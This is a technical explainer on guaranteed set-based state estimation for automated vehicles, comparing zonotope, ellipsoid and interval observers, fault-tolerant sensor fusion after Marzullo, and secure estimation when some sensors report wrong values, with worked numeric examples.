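| Stereo camera | 49.5 ± 2.3 m | 47.2 to 51.8 m |

The camera's bound is wider here than the earlier 1.5 m because that figure holds only up to about 40 m. Only gaps from 48.4 to 48.8 m appear in all four rows, so they form the new set, which is 0.4 m wide compared with 1.04 m for the prediction. Without readings, the set would widen by 0.04 m at every step. If no gap appeared in all four rows, at least one assumption would be false, so an empty set can serve as an alarm.

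### Boxes, ellipsoids and zonotopes

For a single quantity, the set is an interval. A planner needs several quantities at once, and then the shape of the set matters. Suppose the example car keeps a constant but imperfectly known speed, and no readings arrive for the next second. The range of possible gaps moves from 48.4–48.8 m to 33.2–34.0 m. The lidar then reads 33.3 m, so the gap is at most 33.5 m. The car must have covered at least 48.4 − 33.5 = 14.9 m in that second, which rules out speeds below 14.9 m/s. A distance reading can narrow the speed range in this way only if the set records which speeds are possible at each gap.

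A **box** gives a lower and an upper limit for each component separately, so it can't represent the link between components. An **ellipsoid** is a stretched and rotated ball. With centre c and shape matrix P, it contains every x that satisfies (x − c)ᵀP⁻¹(x − c) ≤ 1. An ellipsoid can represent the link, but it fits badly around a box. With n components, an ellipsoid that encloses a box and has its axes in the same proportions is √n times as wide as the box along each axis.

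A **zonotope** is a centre plus a sum of line segments, called generators. It contains every point c + Gξ, where the columns of G are the generators and each component of ξ lies between −1 and 1. For the car after one second, the zonotope is

gap = 33.6 + 0.2a − 0.2b  and  speed = 15 + 0.2b

The number a sets the gap's initial value within its interval, and b sets the speed. Since b appears in both formulas, a higher speed goes with a smaller gap.

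A **constrained zonotope** adds linear equations that the components of ξ must satisfy. The lidar reading means that gap = 33.3 + 0.2c, with c between −1 and 1. Setting the two expressions for the gap equal gives a − b − c = −1.5, and the zonotope with this equation added represents the intersection exactly.

Silvestre (2024), in *Comparison of Recent Advances in Set-membership Techniques*, describes which operations can be computed exactly for each shape of set. When the exact result doesn't have the required shape, software uses an outer approximation, a larger set of that shape that contains the exact result.

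| Shape | Apply the motion model | Add the disturbance | Intersect with a reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Box | Outer | Exact | Outer, unless the reading measures one component directly |
| Ellipsoid | Exact | Outer | Outer |
| Zonotope | Exact | Exact | Outer |
| Constrained zonotope | Exact | Exact | Exact |

Outer approximations keep the guarantee but add width, which can accumulate over repeated steps. Engineers call this the wrapping effect. Suppose the set is a square and the motion model turns it by 45 degrees. The smallest upright box around the turned square is 1.41 times as wide as the original. Eight such turns return the square to its starting position, but if the software draws a new box around the previous one after each turn, the last box is 16 times as wide as the original square.

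For zonotopes, the loss occurs at the intersection. The usual formula replaces the centre c with c + λ(y − Cc) and the generators G with (I − λC)G, and adds a generator, σλ. The result contains the true intersection for any vector λ, so the software can pick one that keeps the set small. A common choice minimises the sum of the squared entries of all the generators. For the example car, this gives λ = (2/3, −1/3), with the following results.

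| Shape | Gap | Speed |
|---|---|---|
| Box | 33.20 to 33.50 m | 14.80 to 15.20 m/s |
| Zonotope | 33.13 to 33.67 m | 14.83 to 15.37 m/s |
| Constrained zonotope | 33.20 to 33.50 m | 14.90 to 15.20 m/s |

The zonotope even includes speeds above the 15.2 m/s that the car started with. A program can avoid this by also storing the box and using whichever limit is tighter.

Silvestre compared these shapes on several textbook models. For an electric motor, the volume of the set after 20 steps was 4.85 with boxes, 1.08 with ellipsoids, 0.131 with zonotopes and 0.105 with constrained zonotopes. For a vehicle suspension, the boxes grew without limit. In a test with an inverted pendulum, ellipsoids had an average volume of about 4,150, against 1,340 for constrained zonotopes, even though all the error bounds were round, which should favour ellipsoids. The constrained convex generator, a newer shape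 that combines balls and line segments, averaged 668.

An exact description of the set keeps growing. Each prediction can add generators for the new disturbance, and each reading adds an equation and a generator to a constrained zonotope. With three sensors and ten steps a second, the example car would accumulate 1,800 equations a minute. Software therefore regularly replaces the set with a simpler one that contains it, for example by exchanging the shortest generators of a zonotope for a box around them. Althoff and Rath found that the choice of reduction method changed the widths for the measured parts of the state by less than 18%.

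### Three families of observer

Control engineers call a program that estimates a state from readings an observer. The predict-and-intersect cycle is a **strip-based observer**. A **set-propagation observer** avoids intersections, which suits ellipsoids and zonotopes. It builds on the Luenberger observer, a standard estimator that corrects its prediction by a multiple L of the difference between the actual reading and the expected one. With sets in place of single values, the update is

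Sₖ₊₁ = (A − LC) Sₖ ⊕ B uₖ ⊕ L yₖ ⊕ (−L)V ⊕ W

This set contains the true state for any L. A correct reading y equals Cx + v, so y − Cx − v is zero, and adding L(y − Cx − v) to the motion equation doesn't change it. Replacing the unknown x, v and w with the sets that contain them gives the formula.

Suppose the gap is again between 49.5 and 50.5 m, and the lidar reads 50.1 m. With L = 0.5, the set for the next step is 48.18 to 48.92 m. Intersecting first and then predicting would give 48.38 to 48.82 m. With L = 1 the formula gives the same interval, so the result depends heavily on the choice of L. But even the best L can't always match an intersection. *A Comparison of Set-Based Observers for Nonlinear Systems* (Holzinger and Althoff, 2026) gives the example of a ball cut by a strip, which has both flat and curved sides. No combination of stretching and adding the original sets produces that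 shape.

An **interval observer** computes the lower and upper limits separately. The largest possible gap, for instance, is the old upper limit minus the shortest distance the car could have covered. This is simple when the system is monotone, meaning that raising one quantity always moves another in the same direction. Many systems are not monotone and need more complicated formulas. Holzinger and Althoff found no pure interval observer for general nonlinear systems in discrete time, so they also count methods that compute the limits separately and then intersect them with the readings as interval observers.

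The families also differ in when they deliver a result. A strip-based observer can finish only after the latest reading arrives, so its set is slightly late for controlling the car. A set-propagation observer can have the set for the next step ready before that step begins. Althoff and Rath estimate that a strip-based observer could make up for the delay with one extra prediction, taking about 0.1 ms.

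### Curved equations and rounding errors

These formulas require linear equations for the motion and the readings. The equations for turning and for distance in two dimensions are nonlinear, so software usually replaces each curve with a straight line near the current estimate. For a point 50 m ahead, treating the arc as a straight line causes an error of 0.3 mm if the heading is uncertain by 0.2 degrees. If the heading is uncertain by 5 degrees, the error is 19 cm, nearly the lidar's whole allowance.

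The guarantee still holds if the software computes a limit for this error, called the linearisation remainder, and adds it to the set. Some published methods omit this step. Calafiore (2026) points out in *Set-Membership Localization via Range Measurements* that the ellipsoids these methods produce are only approximations and often exclude possible states.

Calafiore avoids linearisation for a vehicle that measures its distance to beacons at known positions. Squaring a distance gives an equation that contains the square of the unknown position. Subtracting one beacon's equation from another's cancels this square and leaves an exact linear equation, so four beacons give six linear equations, one for each pair. Together with the largest possible distance to each beacon, these equations define a region that must contain the vehicle, and standard optimisation finds a box or an ellipsoid around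 it. The method needs no initial guess, so it could supply the starting set that the other observers need.

Adding the remainder can make the set keep growing, because a wider set produces a larger remainder, which widens the set further. For small angles, doubling the heading uncertainty roughly quadruples the remainder. In *Guaranteed State Estimation in CORA 2021*, a paper on a software toolbox for such computations, Althoff (2021) warns that if an observer linearises at every step, its sets are no longer guaranteed to settle to a stable size. Althoff recommends a separate safety layer for when the sets grow too large.

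Computers also round their results. Standard double precision stores about 16 significant digits, so a rounding error in a 50 m gap is far smaller than an atom. Single precision stores only about seven. A car's coordinates relative to the centre of the Earth run to millions of metres, where neighbouring single-precision numbers can be 0.5 m apart, so rounding can shift a coordinate by 0.25 m, more than the lidar's error bound.

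Software can keep the proof strict by rounding every lower limit down and every upper limit up. Numerical optimisation needs similar care because a solver stops once its answer is within a small tolerance, so a limit may come out slightly too tight. Widening the limits by a small margin is usually enough, but someone has to justify the size of that margin.

### How the observers compare

Althoff and Rath tested 18 observers on a simulated car that changed lanes twice at 15 m/s. The state had six components, including the car's sideways position, steering angle and sideslip, which is the angle between the direction the car points and the direction it moves. Sensors measured the sideways position, sideways acceleration and steering angle every 10 ms. The results below are in metres, converted from the published ratios for the sideways position.

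| Observer | Typical half-width of the sideways position | Time per step |
|---|---|---|
| Strip-based, constrained zonotopes (CZN-A) | 0.09 m | 3.4 ms |
| Strip-based, zonotopes (PRad-C-II) | 0.10 m | 0.27 ms |
| Strip-based, zonotopes (FRad-A) | 0.25 m | 0.55 ms |
| Interval observer (Hinf-G) | 0.31 m | 0.25 ms |
| Set-propagation, zonotopes (FRad-C) | 0.34 m | 0.47 ms |
| Set-propagation, ellipsoids (ESO-C) | 0.45 m | 0.05 ms |
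| Strip-based, ellipsoids (ESO-A) | 8.9 m | 1.1 ms |

A half-width of 8.9 m covers several lanes, so a planner could not use it. The ellipsoids did badly even though the researchers gave them starting sets and error bounds that fit inside those of the zonotopes.

Constrained zonotopes were the tightest or within 5% of the tightest for all six components. But a planner usually needs explicit limits, such as the farthest left the car could be, and finding these in a constrained zonotope means solving optimisation problems. This took another 492 ms, almost 50 times the length of a step, compared with 0.1 ms for an ordinary zonotope. On the laptop used in the test, an ordinary zonotope was therefore the better choice for a planner, and PRad-C-II was fast and bounded the position tightly. It did less well on quantities that no sensor measured, such as the steering rate, where its limits were almost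 five times as wide as the best.

No sensor measured sideslip either, and even the best observer couldn't make up for this, leaving sideslip uncertain by about 8 degrees in each direction.

The ranking changes for nonlinear systems. Holzinger and Althoff ran 14 observers for 100 steps on an oscillator with weak and strong nonlinearity, and on chains of 6 and 30 connected water tanks. None of these systems is a vehicle, but the tests show how nonlinearity and system size affect the methods.

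| Test | Observers that finished | Smallest average width |
|---|---|---|
| Oscillator, weakly nonlinear | 14 of 14 | Ellipsoids (ESO-E) |
| Oscillator, strongly nonlinear | 10 of 14 | Constrained zonotopes (CZN-B) |
| 6 tanks | 12 of 14 | Constrained zonotopes (CZDC) |
| 30 tanks | 3 of 14 | Interval method (pDTDI) |

The ellipsoidal observer performed best on the easiest test but failed on the strongly nonlinear one. With 30 tanks, some methods needed too much computation. Others produced sets that grew until they included negative water levels, for which the equations have no solution. Such a set is useless even though it can still contain the true state when the program breaks down.

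Three methods finished the test with 30 tanks. Two were interval methods, which took 195 and 326 ms per step, within the 500 ms between readings. The third, based on zonotopes, took 1,256 ms. The interval method pDTDI splits the range of each component into slices, five in these tests, and predicts each slice separately. There is less curvature within a narrow slice, which helps explain pDTDI's tight results.

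The choice of observer depends on the number of state components and on how strongly the motion curves within one step, so a designer can't pick one from a general ranking. Keeping the state small also helps, for instance by tracking each nearby vehicle separately.

### A test on recorded lidar data

In May 2026, Zhu and colleagues published one of the more thorough tests on real sensors. Their lidar-inertial odometry system tracks a robot's movement by matching each lidar scan to a map of earlier scans and using inertial sensors between scans. It outputs ellipsoids that should contain the robot's true position and orientation.

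The researchers started from the manufacturers' figures for accuracy, resolution and bias, then checked them against separate calibration recordings. They set each error bound by multiplying the largest calibration error by a fixed factor, and never went below the manufacturer's maximum error. They chose the bounds without using the test routes and kept them the same for every recording from the same sensors.

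Each lidar point has one bound on its distance error and another on its angle error, which together give a small ellipsoid around the point. The matching step finds the position and orientation at which the scan best fits flat surfaces in the map. A formula gives the shift in this best fit caused by an error in each point, and adding up the shifts gives an ellipsoid for the robot's position and orientation. The filter then predicts separate ellipsoids for position, velocity and orientation from the inertial readings, intersects them with those from the lidar, and encloses each intersection in a new ellipsoid.

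As the robot moves, the system starts new local maps. Each one begins at an uncertain position, so the system carries this uncertainty into the new map. The sets for the overall position therefore tend to grow along the route.

Several steps linearise nonlinear equations, which leaves remainders. To estimate the largest remainder, the researchers drew random errors from within the bounds, computed the exact remainder for each, and enlarged the biggest one by a safety factor. The result probably covers the true maximum, but random sampling can miss the worst combination of errors. They also treated the mounting error between the lidar and the inertial unit as negligible. The computed set is therefore not proven to contain the true state, even if every sensor stays within its bounds.

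The tests used 24 recordings from three public datasets. M2DGR comes from a wheeled robot, NTU VIRAL from a drone, and SubT-MRS from robots in difficult places such as caves and corridors. For comparison, the researchers used the 99.73% confidence regions of four probabilistic methods: FAST-LIO2, LIO-EKF, PALoc and one by Brossard and colleagues. The table gives the average share of true positions inside each method's limits. Where the researchers tried several noise settings, it shows the best average.

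| Method | M2DGR | NTU VIRAL | SubT-MRS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Brossard and colleagues | 85% | 69% | 77% |
| PALoc | 74% | 47% | 39% |
| LIO-EKF | 7% | 24% | 45% |
| FAST-LIO2 | 0.05% | 0% | 0% |

FAST-LIO2 was the most accurate on the drone recordings, with an average error of 0.08 m, compared with 0.13 m for the centres of the ellipsoids, but it estimated its own error poorly. The error bounds from the method of Brossard and colleagues contained the true state more often, but the method's average error on the same recordings was 12 m.

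The 100% is impressive, but it comes from only 24 recordings, none of them from a car in traffic. Even if the recordings were a random sample of conditions, violations could still occur in up to 12% of recordings, at 95% confidence.

The most instructive result came from switching off the system's check for directions in which the lidar can't reliably fix the robot's position. In a long corridor, the walls fix the robot's sideways position, but scans look much the same from any point along it, so the matching step can settle on the wrong place. The check shifts the scan in each direction and measures how quickly the fit worsens. If the fit hardly changes in some direction, the system uses the wider inertial prediction for that direction instead of the lidar.

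Without this check, average coverage on SubT-MRS fell from 100% to 51%. Coverage was 0.5% in a cave and 0% in the long corridor, but still 99% or more on the two urban recordings. The sensors and their error bounds were the same in both versions, so the failure came from the matching step. The guarantee therefore also depends on the check recognising uninformative surroundings, using thresholds that the designers choose. A car in a tunnel or between long noise barriers could face the same problem.

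Coverage alone is also a poor measure of usefulness, since a large enough set covers everything. Zhu and colleagues report set sizes only for their indoor tests, where the intervals were 1.79 m long on average, or about 0.9 m in each direction. A car 1.8 m wide in the middle of a 3.5 m lane has 0.85 m of space on each side, so intervals of this size could not show that the car was in its lane.

In the same indoor tests, PALoc also reached 100% coverage when the researchers assumed more noise, but its intervals were 3.39 m long. Zhu and colleagues attribute the probabilistic methods' poor coverage to their use of a bell curve. PALoc's indoor result suggests that the noise settings also matter, though no setting fixed FAST-LIO2's poor coverage.

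### Protection levels

Zhu and colleagues call their ellipsoids protection levels, a term from satellite navigation. Gupta and Gao (2021), in *Data-Driven Protection Levels for Camera and 3D Map-based Safe Urban Localization*, explain the original, probabilistic meaning. A protection level PL is a limit on the position error that satisfies

P(|error| ≤ PL) ≥ 1 − IR

where IR, the integrity risk, is the probability of a larger error that the designer accepts. The system compares the protection level with an alarm limit, the largest error that is still safe. For the car in its lane, the sideways alarm limit would be at most 0.85 m. If the protection level exceeds it, the car should stop relying on its position, even though the position may happen to be right.

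Satellite receivers can compute protection levels from a known relation between errors in the measured signals and errors in position. Some methods also exclude faulty signals and compare the positions that the remaining ones give. Camera images have no similarly simple relation between image errors and position errors, because the error depends on buildings, lighting and what is in view.

Gupta and Gao therefore trained a neural network to compare the camera image with a lidar map and estimate how far off an assumed position is. The system repeats this estimate for many assumed positions near the current one. If the network were perfect, every estimate would imply the same position for the car, so their spread indicates how far to trust the network. The system gives outliers less weight, combines the estimates into a probability distribution, and uses it to calculate separate limits for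 the sideways, forward and vertical errors.

A probabilistic protection level is only as accurate as the error distribution it assumes, especially in the tails. For example, if an error follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 0.1 m, the protection level for an integrity risk of one in ten million is 0.53 m. Few datasets contain enough rare errors to check such a figure, and a neural network may have to process scenes unlike any in its training data.

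A protection level computed from an enclosure needs no error distribution, but it gives no probability of failure. Comparing it with a protection level based on a distribution requires an estimate of how often the enclosure's assumptions fail. Suppose the lidar bound, the radar bound and the motion model each fail at most once in 1,000 hours. If the starting set is correct and nothing else can go wrong, the enclosure fails to contain the true state at most three times in 1,000 hours. This holds even if the failures are related, because simultaneous failures only reduce the number of separate events.

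Ehambram locates cars in cities by combining probabilistic methods, which tend to understate the error, with set-based methods, which tend to overstate it. An interval method first uses a building map, lidar and satellite data to narrow down where the car can be. A probabilistic method then searches that region for the most likely positions, which gives the planner a single best estimate as well as outer limits. A later stage narrows the region further by adding probabilistic constraints, so the smaller region is only as reliable as those constraints.

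## Tolerating wrong sensors without losing the true state

The observers described so far keep only the states that agree with every reading, so one sensor whose error exceeds its bound can remove the true state from the set. In the earlier step, the prediction allowed gaps from 47.98 to 49.02 m. Suppose the true gap is 48.5 m. The radar allows 47.8 to 48.8 m and the camera 47.2 to 51.8 m, but a fault makes the lidar read 52.0 m, so it allows 51.8 to 52.2 m. No gap satisfies the prediction and all three sensors, so the set is empty. Niazi, Alanwar and colleagues (2023) point out in *Resilient set-based state estimation for linear time-invariant systems using zonotopes* that an attacker needs only one sensor to cause this.

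An empty set at least reveals the problem. A smaller fault, like the 0.25 m drift earlier, can go unnoticed. If the lidar reads 48.9 m, the intersection runs from 48.7 to 48.8 m and excludes the true gap.

### Marzullo's rule

*Tolerating Failures of Continuous-Valued Sensors* (Marzullo, 1990) gives a rule that keeps the true value as long as at most f of n sensors are wrong. The software keeps every value that lies in at least n − f of the sensors' intervals. A value that lies in fewer can't be the true one, because more than f sensors would then have to be wrong.

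The example car has three sensors and a fault limit of one, so it keeps only the gap values that fall within at least two sensors' intervals. When the lidar reads 52.0 m, the radar and camera intervals overlap from 47.8 to 48.8 m. The camera's interval ends at 51.8 m, where the lidar's begins, so the car keeps that point too. The prediction rules out that point and narrows the remaining range to 47.98 to 48.8 m, which contains the true gap.

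The software finds these values by sorting the endpoints of all the intervals and going through them from lowest to highest. It adds one to a counter where an interval begins, subtracts one where an interval ends, and keeps the stretches where the counter is at least n − f. The running time grows roughly as n log n, so it is negligible for the number of sensors on a car.

Marzullo's version returns one interval, from the lowest value kept to the highest, because the control programs it was meant for take a single interval from a sensor. Without the prediction, that interval would run from 47.8 to 51.8 m for the example car, and most of it would agree only with the camera. A **relaxed intersection** keeps the separate pieces instead. It contains every state that agrees with at least n − f of the n sensors.

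The table shows the relaxed intersection within the prediction for three lidar readings. In each case, the true gap is 48.5 m and the radar and camera are correct.

| Lidar reading | Fault limit 0 | Fault limit 1 | Fault limit 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48.6 m (correct) | 48.4 to 48.8 m | 47.98 to 48.8 m | 47.98 to 49.02 m |
| 52.0 m | Empty | 47.98 to 48.8 m | 47.98 to 49.02 m |
| 48.9 m | 48.7 to 48.8 m, true gap lost | 47.98 to 49.02 m | 47.98 to 49.02 m |

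Allowing for one fault roughly doubles the width of the interval, from 0.40 to 0.82 m, even when every sensor works. The correct lidar reading then adds nothing, because the radar and camera alone give the same interval. But the planner brakes for the smallest possible gap, which shrinks by only 0.42 m. If two faults are allowed, the readings don't improve on the prediction in this step.

The small fault also harms the estimate more than the large one. A reading of 52.0 m is so far off that it drops out, but a reading of 48.9 m overlaps the camera's interval and keeps the far end of the prediction in the set.

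### How many sensors it takes

The interval from Marzullo's rule contains the true value for any fault limit below n, but it is only useful if it is reasonably narrow. Marzullo proves that if fewer than half of the sensors can be wrong, the result is no wider than the (2f + 1)th narrowest of the sensors' intervals. With three sensors and one possible fault, this is the third narrowest, so the maximum width for the example car is the camera's 4.6 m. Adding another lidar and another radar, still with one possible fault, would give widths of 0.4, 0.4, 1.0, 1.0 and 4.6 m and reduce the maximum to 1.0 m. If half or more of the sensors can be wrong, the sensors alone don't limit the width, because the wrong intervals can be any distance from the true value.

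This theorem assumes that the software can recognise an interval that is much too wide. If a faulty sensor can also overstate its uncertainty without being noticed, tolerating one fault takes four sensors instead of three.

Detected failures are easier to handle. If the software detects that the lidar has stopped sending data, it can subtract one from both n and f, then intersect the radar's and the camera's intervals. However, the lidar has now used up the whole fault limit, so a designer who wants to tolerate a silent lidar and a wrong radar at the same time has to start with a fault limit of two.

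Sensors can also fail intermittently. They don't all measure at the same instant, so the software might read each one at a moment when that sensor is wrong. Marzullo therefore counts every sensor that fails at any time while the software is collecting readings. If the software collects readings over a tenth of a second, and the lidar is wrong for the first half and the radar for the second, that counts as two faults.

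A position on the road has at least two components. *Masking Failures of Multidimensional Sensors* (Chew and Marzullo, 1991) extends the rule to such values. The true position still lies in at least n − f of the sensors' sets, but keeping the result small takes more sensors. If each sensor reports a box in d dimensions, 2df + 1 sensors ensure that the box around all points in at least n − f sets is no larger than one of the sensors' boxes. Tolerating one fault this way takes five sensors in two dimensions and seven in three.

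The proof uses the 2d sides of the final box, each of which touches a point that the rule kept. At most f of the sensors' boxes miss any given one of these points, so at most 2df boxes miss at least one. With 2df + 1 sensors, at least one sensor's box contains all these points, and therefore the whole final box.

For circles and spheres, tolerating f faults in d dimensions requires (d + 1)f + 1 sensors, so one fault requires four in a plane and five in space. (A sentence in the paper gives four for spheres, but its theorem gives five.) If all the boxes have the same size and orientation, 2f + 1 sensors are enough in any number of dimensions. Three identical sensors would therefore tolerate one fault, although identical sensors are the most likely to fail together.

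Chew and Marzullo also describe a fast shortcut that applies the interval rule to each axis separately, but it loses information. If a sensor placed a pedestrian on the wrong side of the road, the software would still use that sensor's reading to work out how far ahead the pedestrian is.

### The secure set-based estimator

In Niazi, Chong and colleagues (2023), in *Secure Set-based State Estimation for Safety-Critical Applications under Adversarial Attacks on Sensors*, the same idea becomes a full observer with a motion model. The paper is about attackers, but its definition of an attack covers faults too. Sensor i delivers

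yᵢ = Cᵢ x + vᵢ + aᵢ

where vᵢ is the ordinary error within the bound. The extra term aᵢ is zero for a correct sensor and can have any value for a wrong one. The guarantee rests on four assumptions:

- At most f of the n sensors are wrong at any step. The wrong ones may change from step to step, and f can be as high as n − 1.
- There is a group size c, no larger than n − f, for which every group of c sensors makes the state observable.
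- The starting set is known and contains the true state.
- The bounds on the disturbance and on each sensor's ordinary error are known.

At each step, the algorithm then does the following:

1. **Time update.** It predicts where every state in the previous set could have moved.
2. **Measurement updates.** For each sensor separately, it keeps the predicted states that the sensor's reading allows.
3. **Agreement sets.** For every group of c sensors, it intersects the sets from step 2.
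4. **Union.** It combines all the agreement sets into the new estimate.

When the lidar reads 52.0 m and each group has two sensors, the lidar's measurement update is empty, so both groups that include it have empty agreement sets. The radar and camera are both consistent with 47.98 to 48.8 m, which becomes the estimate. The union of the agreement sets is the relaxed intersection, because it contains exactly the states consistent with at least c sensors. Choosing c = n − f gives the smallest set. Smaller groups keep more states, and with c = 1 the estimate includes every state consistent with at least one sensor.

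The proof that the estimate contains the true state follows the earlier one for Sₖ, except in how it handles the readings. As before, the prediction contains the true state if the previous set did. At least n − f sensors are correct and c is no larger than n − f, so at least one group consists entirely of correct sensors. Each reading in that group is consistent with the true state, so the group's agreement set contains it, and so does the union.

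This argument doesn't use the observability assumption, which concerns the size of the set. A state is observable from some sensors if their error-free readings over several steps would determine it completely. For a state with m components, engineers check whether the matrix with rows C, CA, and so on up to CAᵐ⁻¹ has rank m. The example car's state consists of its gap and its speed. A lidar passes the test because it can determine speed from two successive gap measurements. A wheel sensor fails because it measures only speed.

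If the car counted two wheel sensors as a group, their agreement set would widen by about 0.4 m every second, as the prediction does without readings. Because the union would include that whole set, the estimate would soon be too wide to use, though it would still contain the true gap.

Passing the rank test doesn't ensure a narrow set either. Two lidar readings taken 0.1 s apart, each accurate to 0.2 m, determine the speed only to within 4 m/s. Niazi and colleagues had this problem in a simulation where each sensor made the state observable in theory but barely in practice.

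### Doing without a majority

Estimators that return a single state need more than half of the sensors to be correct. If two sensors point to one state and two to another, the readings look the same whichever pair is wrong, so no method can reliably choose between them. The set-based estimator avoids this problem by keeping both states.

Niazi and colleagues illustrate this with three sensors that measure a single number, each accurate to within 0.1 when working correctly. The true value is 4, and two of the sensors read about 10 too low. With a fault limit of two, the estimate consists of two intervals, −6.12 to −5.90 and 3.83 to 4.03. A majority vote would pick the first interval, which doesn't contain the true value. The estimator keeps both intervals but can't determine which one is correct.

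When only one of the three sensors is wrong and the fault limit is one, the estimate is a single interval from 3.88 to 4.03. Its midpoint is off by 0.045, which the paper compares with figures of 0.836 and 1,600.08 for two earlier methods. The comparison is weaker than it looks because 1,600.08 comes from a worst-case formula, while 0.045 is the error in one example.

How much the ambiguity matters depends on the manoeuvre. If the gap to the stopped vehicle is either 30 or 48 m, the example car can brake as if it were 30 m. If a pedestrian could be in either half of the lane, the car may have no safe way past and have to stop. A planner that reacts to every false possibility could therefore stop often.

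Every agreement set lies inside the motion model's prediction, so wrong sensors can never make the estimate larger than it would be with no readings. In the example step, a lidar reading that is off by more than 0.72 m has no effect because its interval lies entirely outside the prediction. Smaller errors can keep the estimate wide, which widens the next prediction and allows larger errors to affect later estimates. Niazi and colleagues leave open how to limit the size of the set over time when most sensors are wrong.

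Computing time is another drawback. Three sensors form three groups of two, but ten sensors with a fault limit of three form 120 groups, and twenty with a limit of six form 38,760. The pieces can also multiply over time. If each of three groups produced a new piece from every old one, there would be 59,049 pieces after ten steps (one second of driving).

The paper suggests deleting pieces that are empty or lie inside others, and merging pieces that overlap. A single zonotope could also enclose all the pieces, but it would include states between separate pieces that the sensors had already ruled out. For a single quantity such as the gap, Marzullo's sorting method doesn't need the groups.

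Niazi and colleagues tested the estimator in two simulations. In the first, the state had two components, and a different pair of the four sensors was wrong at each step. The true state stayed in the estimate. The number of pieces grew over the three steps shown, and merging overlapping pieces reduced that number with little loss of accuracy.

The second simulation tracked the motion of a three-storey building in an earthquake, with a sensor on each floor and one random sensor wrong at each step. The state had six components, and single sensors were of little use in practice. The researchers therefore required the state to be observable from every pair of sensors, which limited them to one wrong sensor at a time. The true state again stayed in the estimate.

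These simulations illustrate the proof but don't test its limits, because the false readings were random. An attacker who knew the algorithm would choose errors that left it with as many pieces as possible. The paper argues that such attacks are hard to compute but doesn't simulate one.

The estimator also improves on the group's earlier version, which required the state to be observable from each sensor alone. That version applied only to stable systems, whose state stays within fixed limits when the inputs and disturbances do. A car's position along a road isn't stable in this sense, so the earlier theorem didn't cover it.

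*Set-Based Methods for Secure State Estimation under Consideration of Cyber-Attack Scenarios* (Rauh, 2026) presents an alternative that avoids ambiguous sets. The software first discards every sensor whose reading doesn't fit the prediction. For each remaining sensor, it then works out which states could have produced several successive readings, and discards the sensor if those states don't fit the prediction. Finally, it intersects the sets of states from the sensors that are left. In an example with sensors accurate to 0.01, the first test caught errors of 3 but missed errors of 0.1.

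This produces a single, usually smaller set, but it gives up part of the guarantee. If a wrong sensor passes both tests, the final intersection can still remove the true state, as it did when the example car's lidar read 48.9 m.

### Tracking a hidden pedestrian

Researchers at KTH Royal Institute of Technology in Stockholm and the truck maker Scania have applied set-based methods to a common traffic danger. A pedestrian is about to use a crossing, but a parked vehicle hides them from an approaching bus or truck. Another vehicle or a roadside sensor can see the pedestrian and radio their possible positions to the bus or truck.

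*Set-Membership Estimation in Shared Situational Awareness for Automated Vehicles in Occluded Scenarios* (Narri, Alanwar and colleagues, 2021), the group's first study, simulated a bus. When there was no pedestrian, data from another vehicle raised the bus's average speed by a third, because the bus no longer had to slow down in case one was there. The data hardly changed the average speed when there was a pedestrian.

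Narri, Alanwar and colleagues then tested the method on Scania's test track in *Situational awareness using set-based estimation and vehicular communication*. For each source of data, the software predicts the area the pedestrian could have reached and intersects it with the latest measurement. The approaching vehicle then intersects the resulting sets from all the sources. On the track, this combined set was smaller than the set from any single source.

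Delays add uncertainty in a system like this. Processing took about 200 ms, during which a pedestrian walking at 1.5 m/s covers 0.3 m, and the researchers widened the sets to allow for this movement. They neglected the radio link's delay, which averaged 20 ms, or 3 cm of walking. A strict guarantee would have to cover the longest delay instead of the average.

In the accompanying simulations, a vehicle without shared data stopped near the parked vehicle whether or not a pedestrian was behind it. With shared data, it stopped about 5 m from the pedestrian, or drove on at its normal speed if the other sources detected nobody. Driving on is safe only if those sources haven't missed anyone, and the set-based guarantee doesn't cover missed detections.

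The test-track method has a fault limit of zero. It assumes that no source reports a false detection, and the paper leaves the case of an empty intersection to future work.

That work followed in December 2025, when the group and researchers at Pennsylvania State University published *Shared Situational Awareness using Hybrid Zonotopes with Confidence Metric* (Narri, Glunt and colleagues, 2025). Each source again produces its own set, but the vehicle keeps every region that at least one source supports, even when the sources conflict. It stores these regions as a hybrid zonotope, which adds on-off variables to a constrained zonotope so that one object can describe several separate regions.

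Each source also gets a confidence value, which is the area of its new set divided by the area of its prediction. The confidence at any point is the sum of the values of the sources whose sets contain that point, divided by the number of sources. At one moment on the test track, a roadside camera had a confidence of 0.90 and a truck that had just detected the pedestrian had 0.01. The confidence where their sets overlapped was about 0.45. Shortly afterwards, both sources had a confidence of 0.88, and so did the overlap.

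The researchers simulated three cases: accurate roadside sensors, sensors with random errors, and one sensor with a constant offset. The vehicle stopped before the crossing every time, even when the offset left little or no overlap between the sets. The simulation software took an average of 0.28 s to compute each 0.1 s step, which is too slow for real-time use. A faster version averaged 0.094 s per step on recordings from Scania's vehicles, which leaves almost no margin for slower steps.

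The confidence value measures how little a new reading narrowed the prediction, not the probability that the source is right. A vague reading that rules nothing out scores 1.0, while a precise first sighting can score 0.01. Each source's prediction also comes from that source's own earlier sets, so a sensor with a constant offset can score highly because its readings are consistent with its earlier ones.

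The combined region contains the pedestrian if at least one source has stayed within its bounds from the start. A single bad reading can make all of a source's later sets wrong. In the estimator of Niazi and colleagues, by contrast, all the sensors share one prediction, so different sensors can be correct at each step.

The guarantee also fails if the planner gives less weight to regions with low confidence. The controller in the simulations does this by braking more gently when confidence is below 0.5, and Narri and colleagues state that this controller offers no rigorous safety guarantee. A planner that avoided every region would keep the guarantee but stop for more false detections.

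### Putting the fault limit to the test

All these guarantees depend on the fault limit, and a single event can exceed it. Suppose the example car's lidar and camera share a clock that stamps their readings 40 ms late. At 15 m/s, this adds 0.6 m to the gap each sensor reports. The lidar has no other error and reads 49.1 m. The camera's own error of 2.1 m is within its bound, but the clock error brings its reading to 51.2 m. The radar has its own clock and still reads 48.3 m.

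| Source | Gaps allowed within the prediction |
|---|---|
| Lidar | 48.9 to 49.02 m |
| Stereo camera | 48.9 to 49.02 m |
| Radar | 47.98 to 48.8 m |

With a fault limit of one, the car keeps the range that at least two sensors allow, 48.9 to 49.02 m. The true gap of 48.5 m falls outside it, and the radar, the only correct sensor, has no effect. Because the range is only 12 cm wide, it looks more precise than anything the working sensors produced. Two sensors were also wrong at once in the simulations by Niazi and colleagues, but random errors seldom match, whereas a late clock shifts both readings in the same direction.

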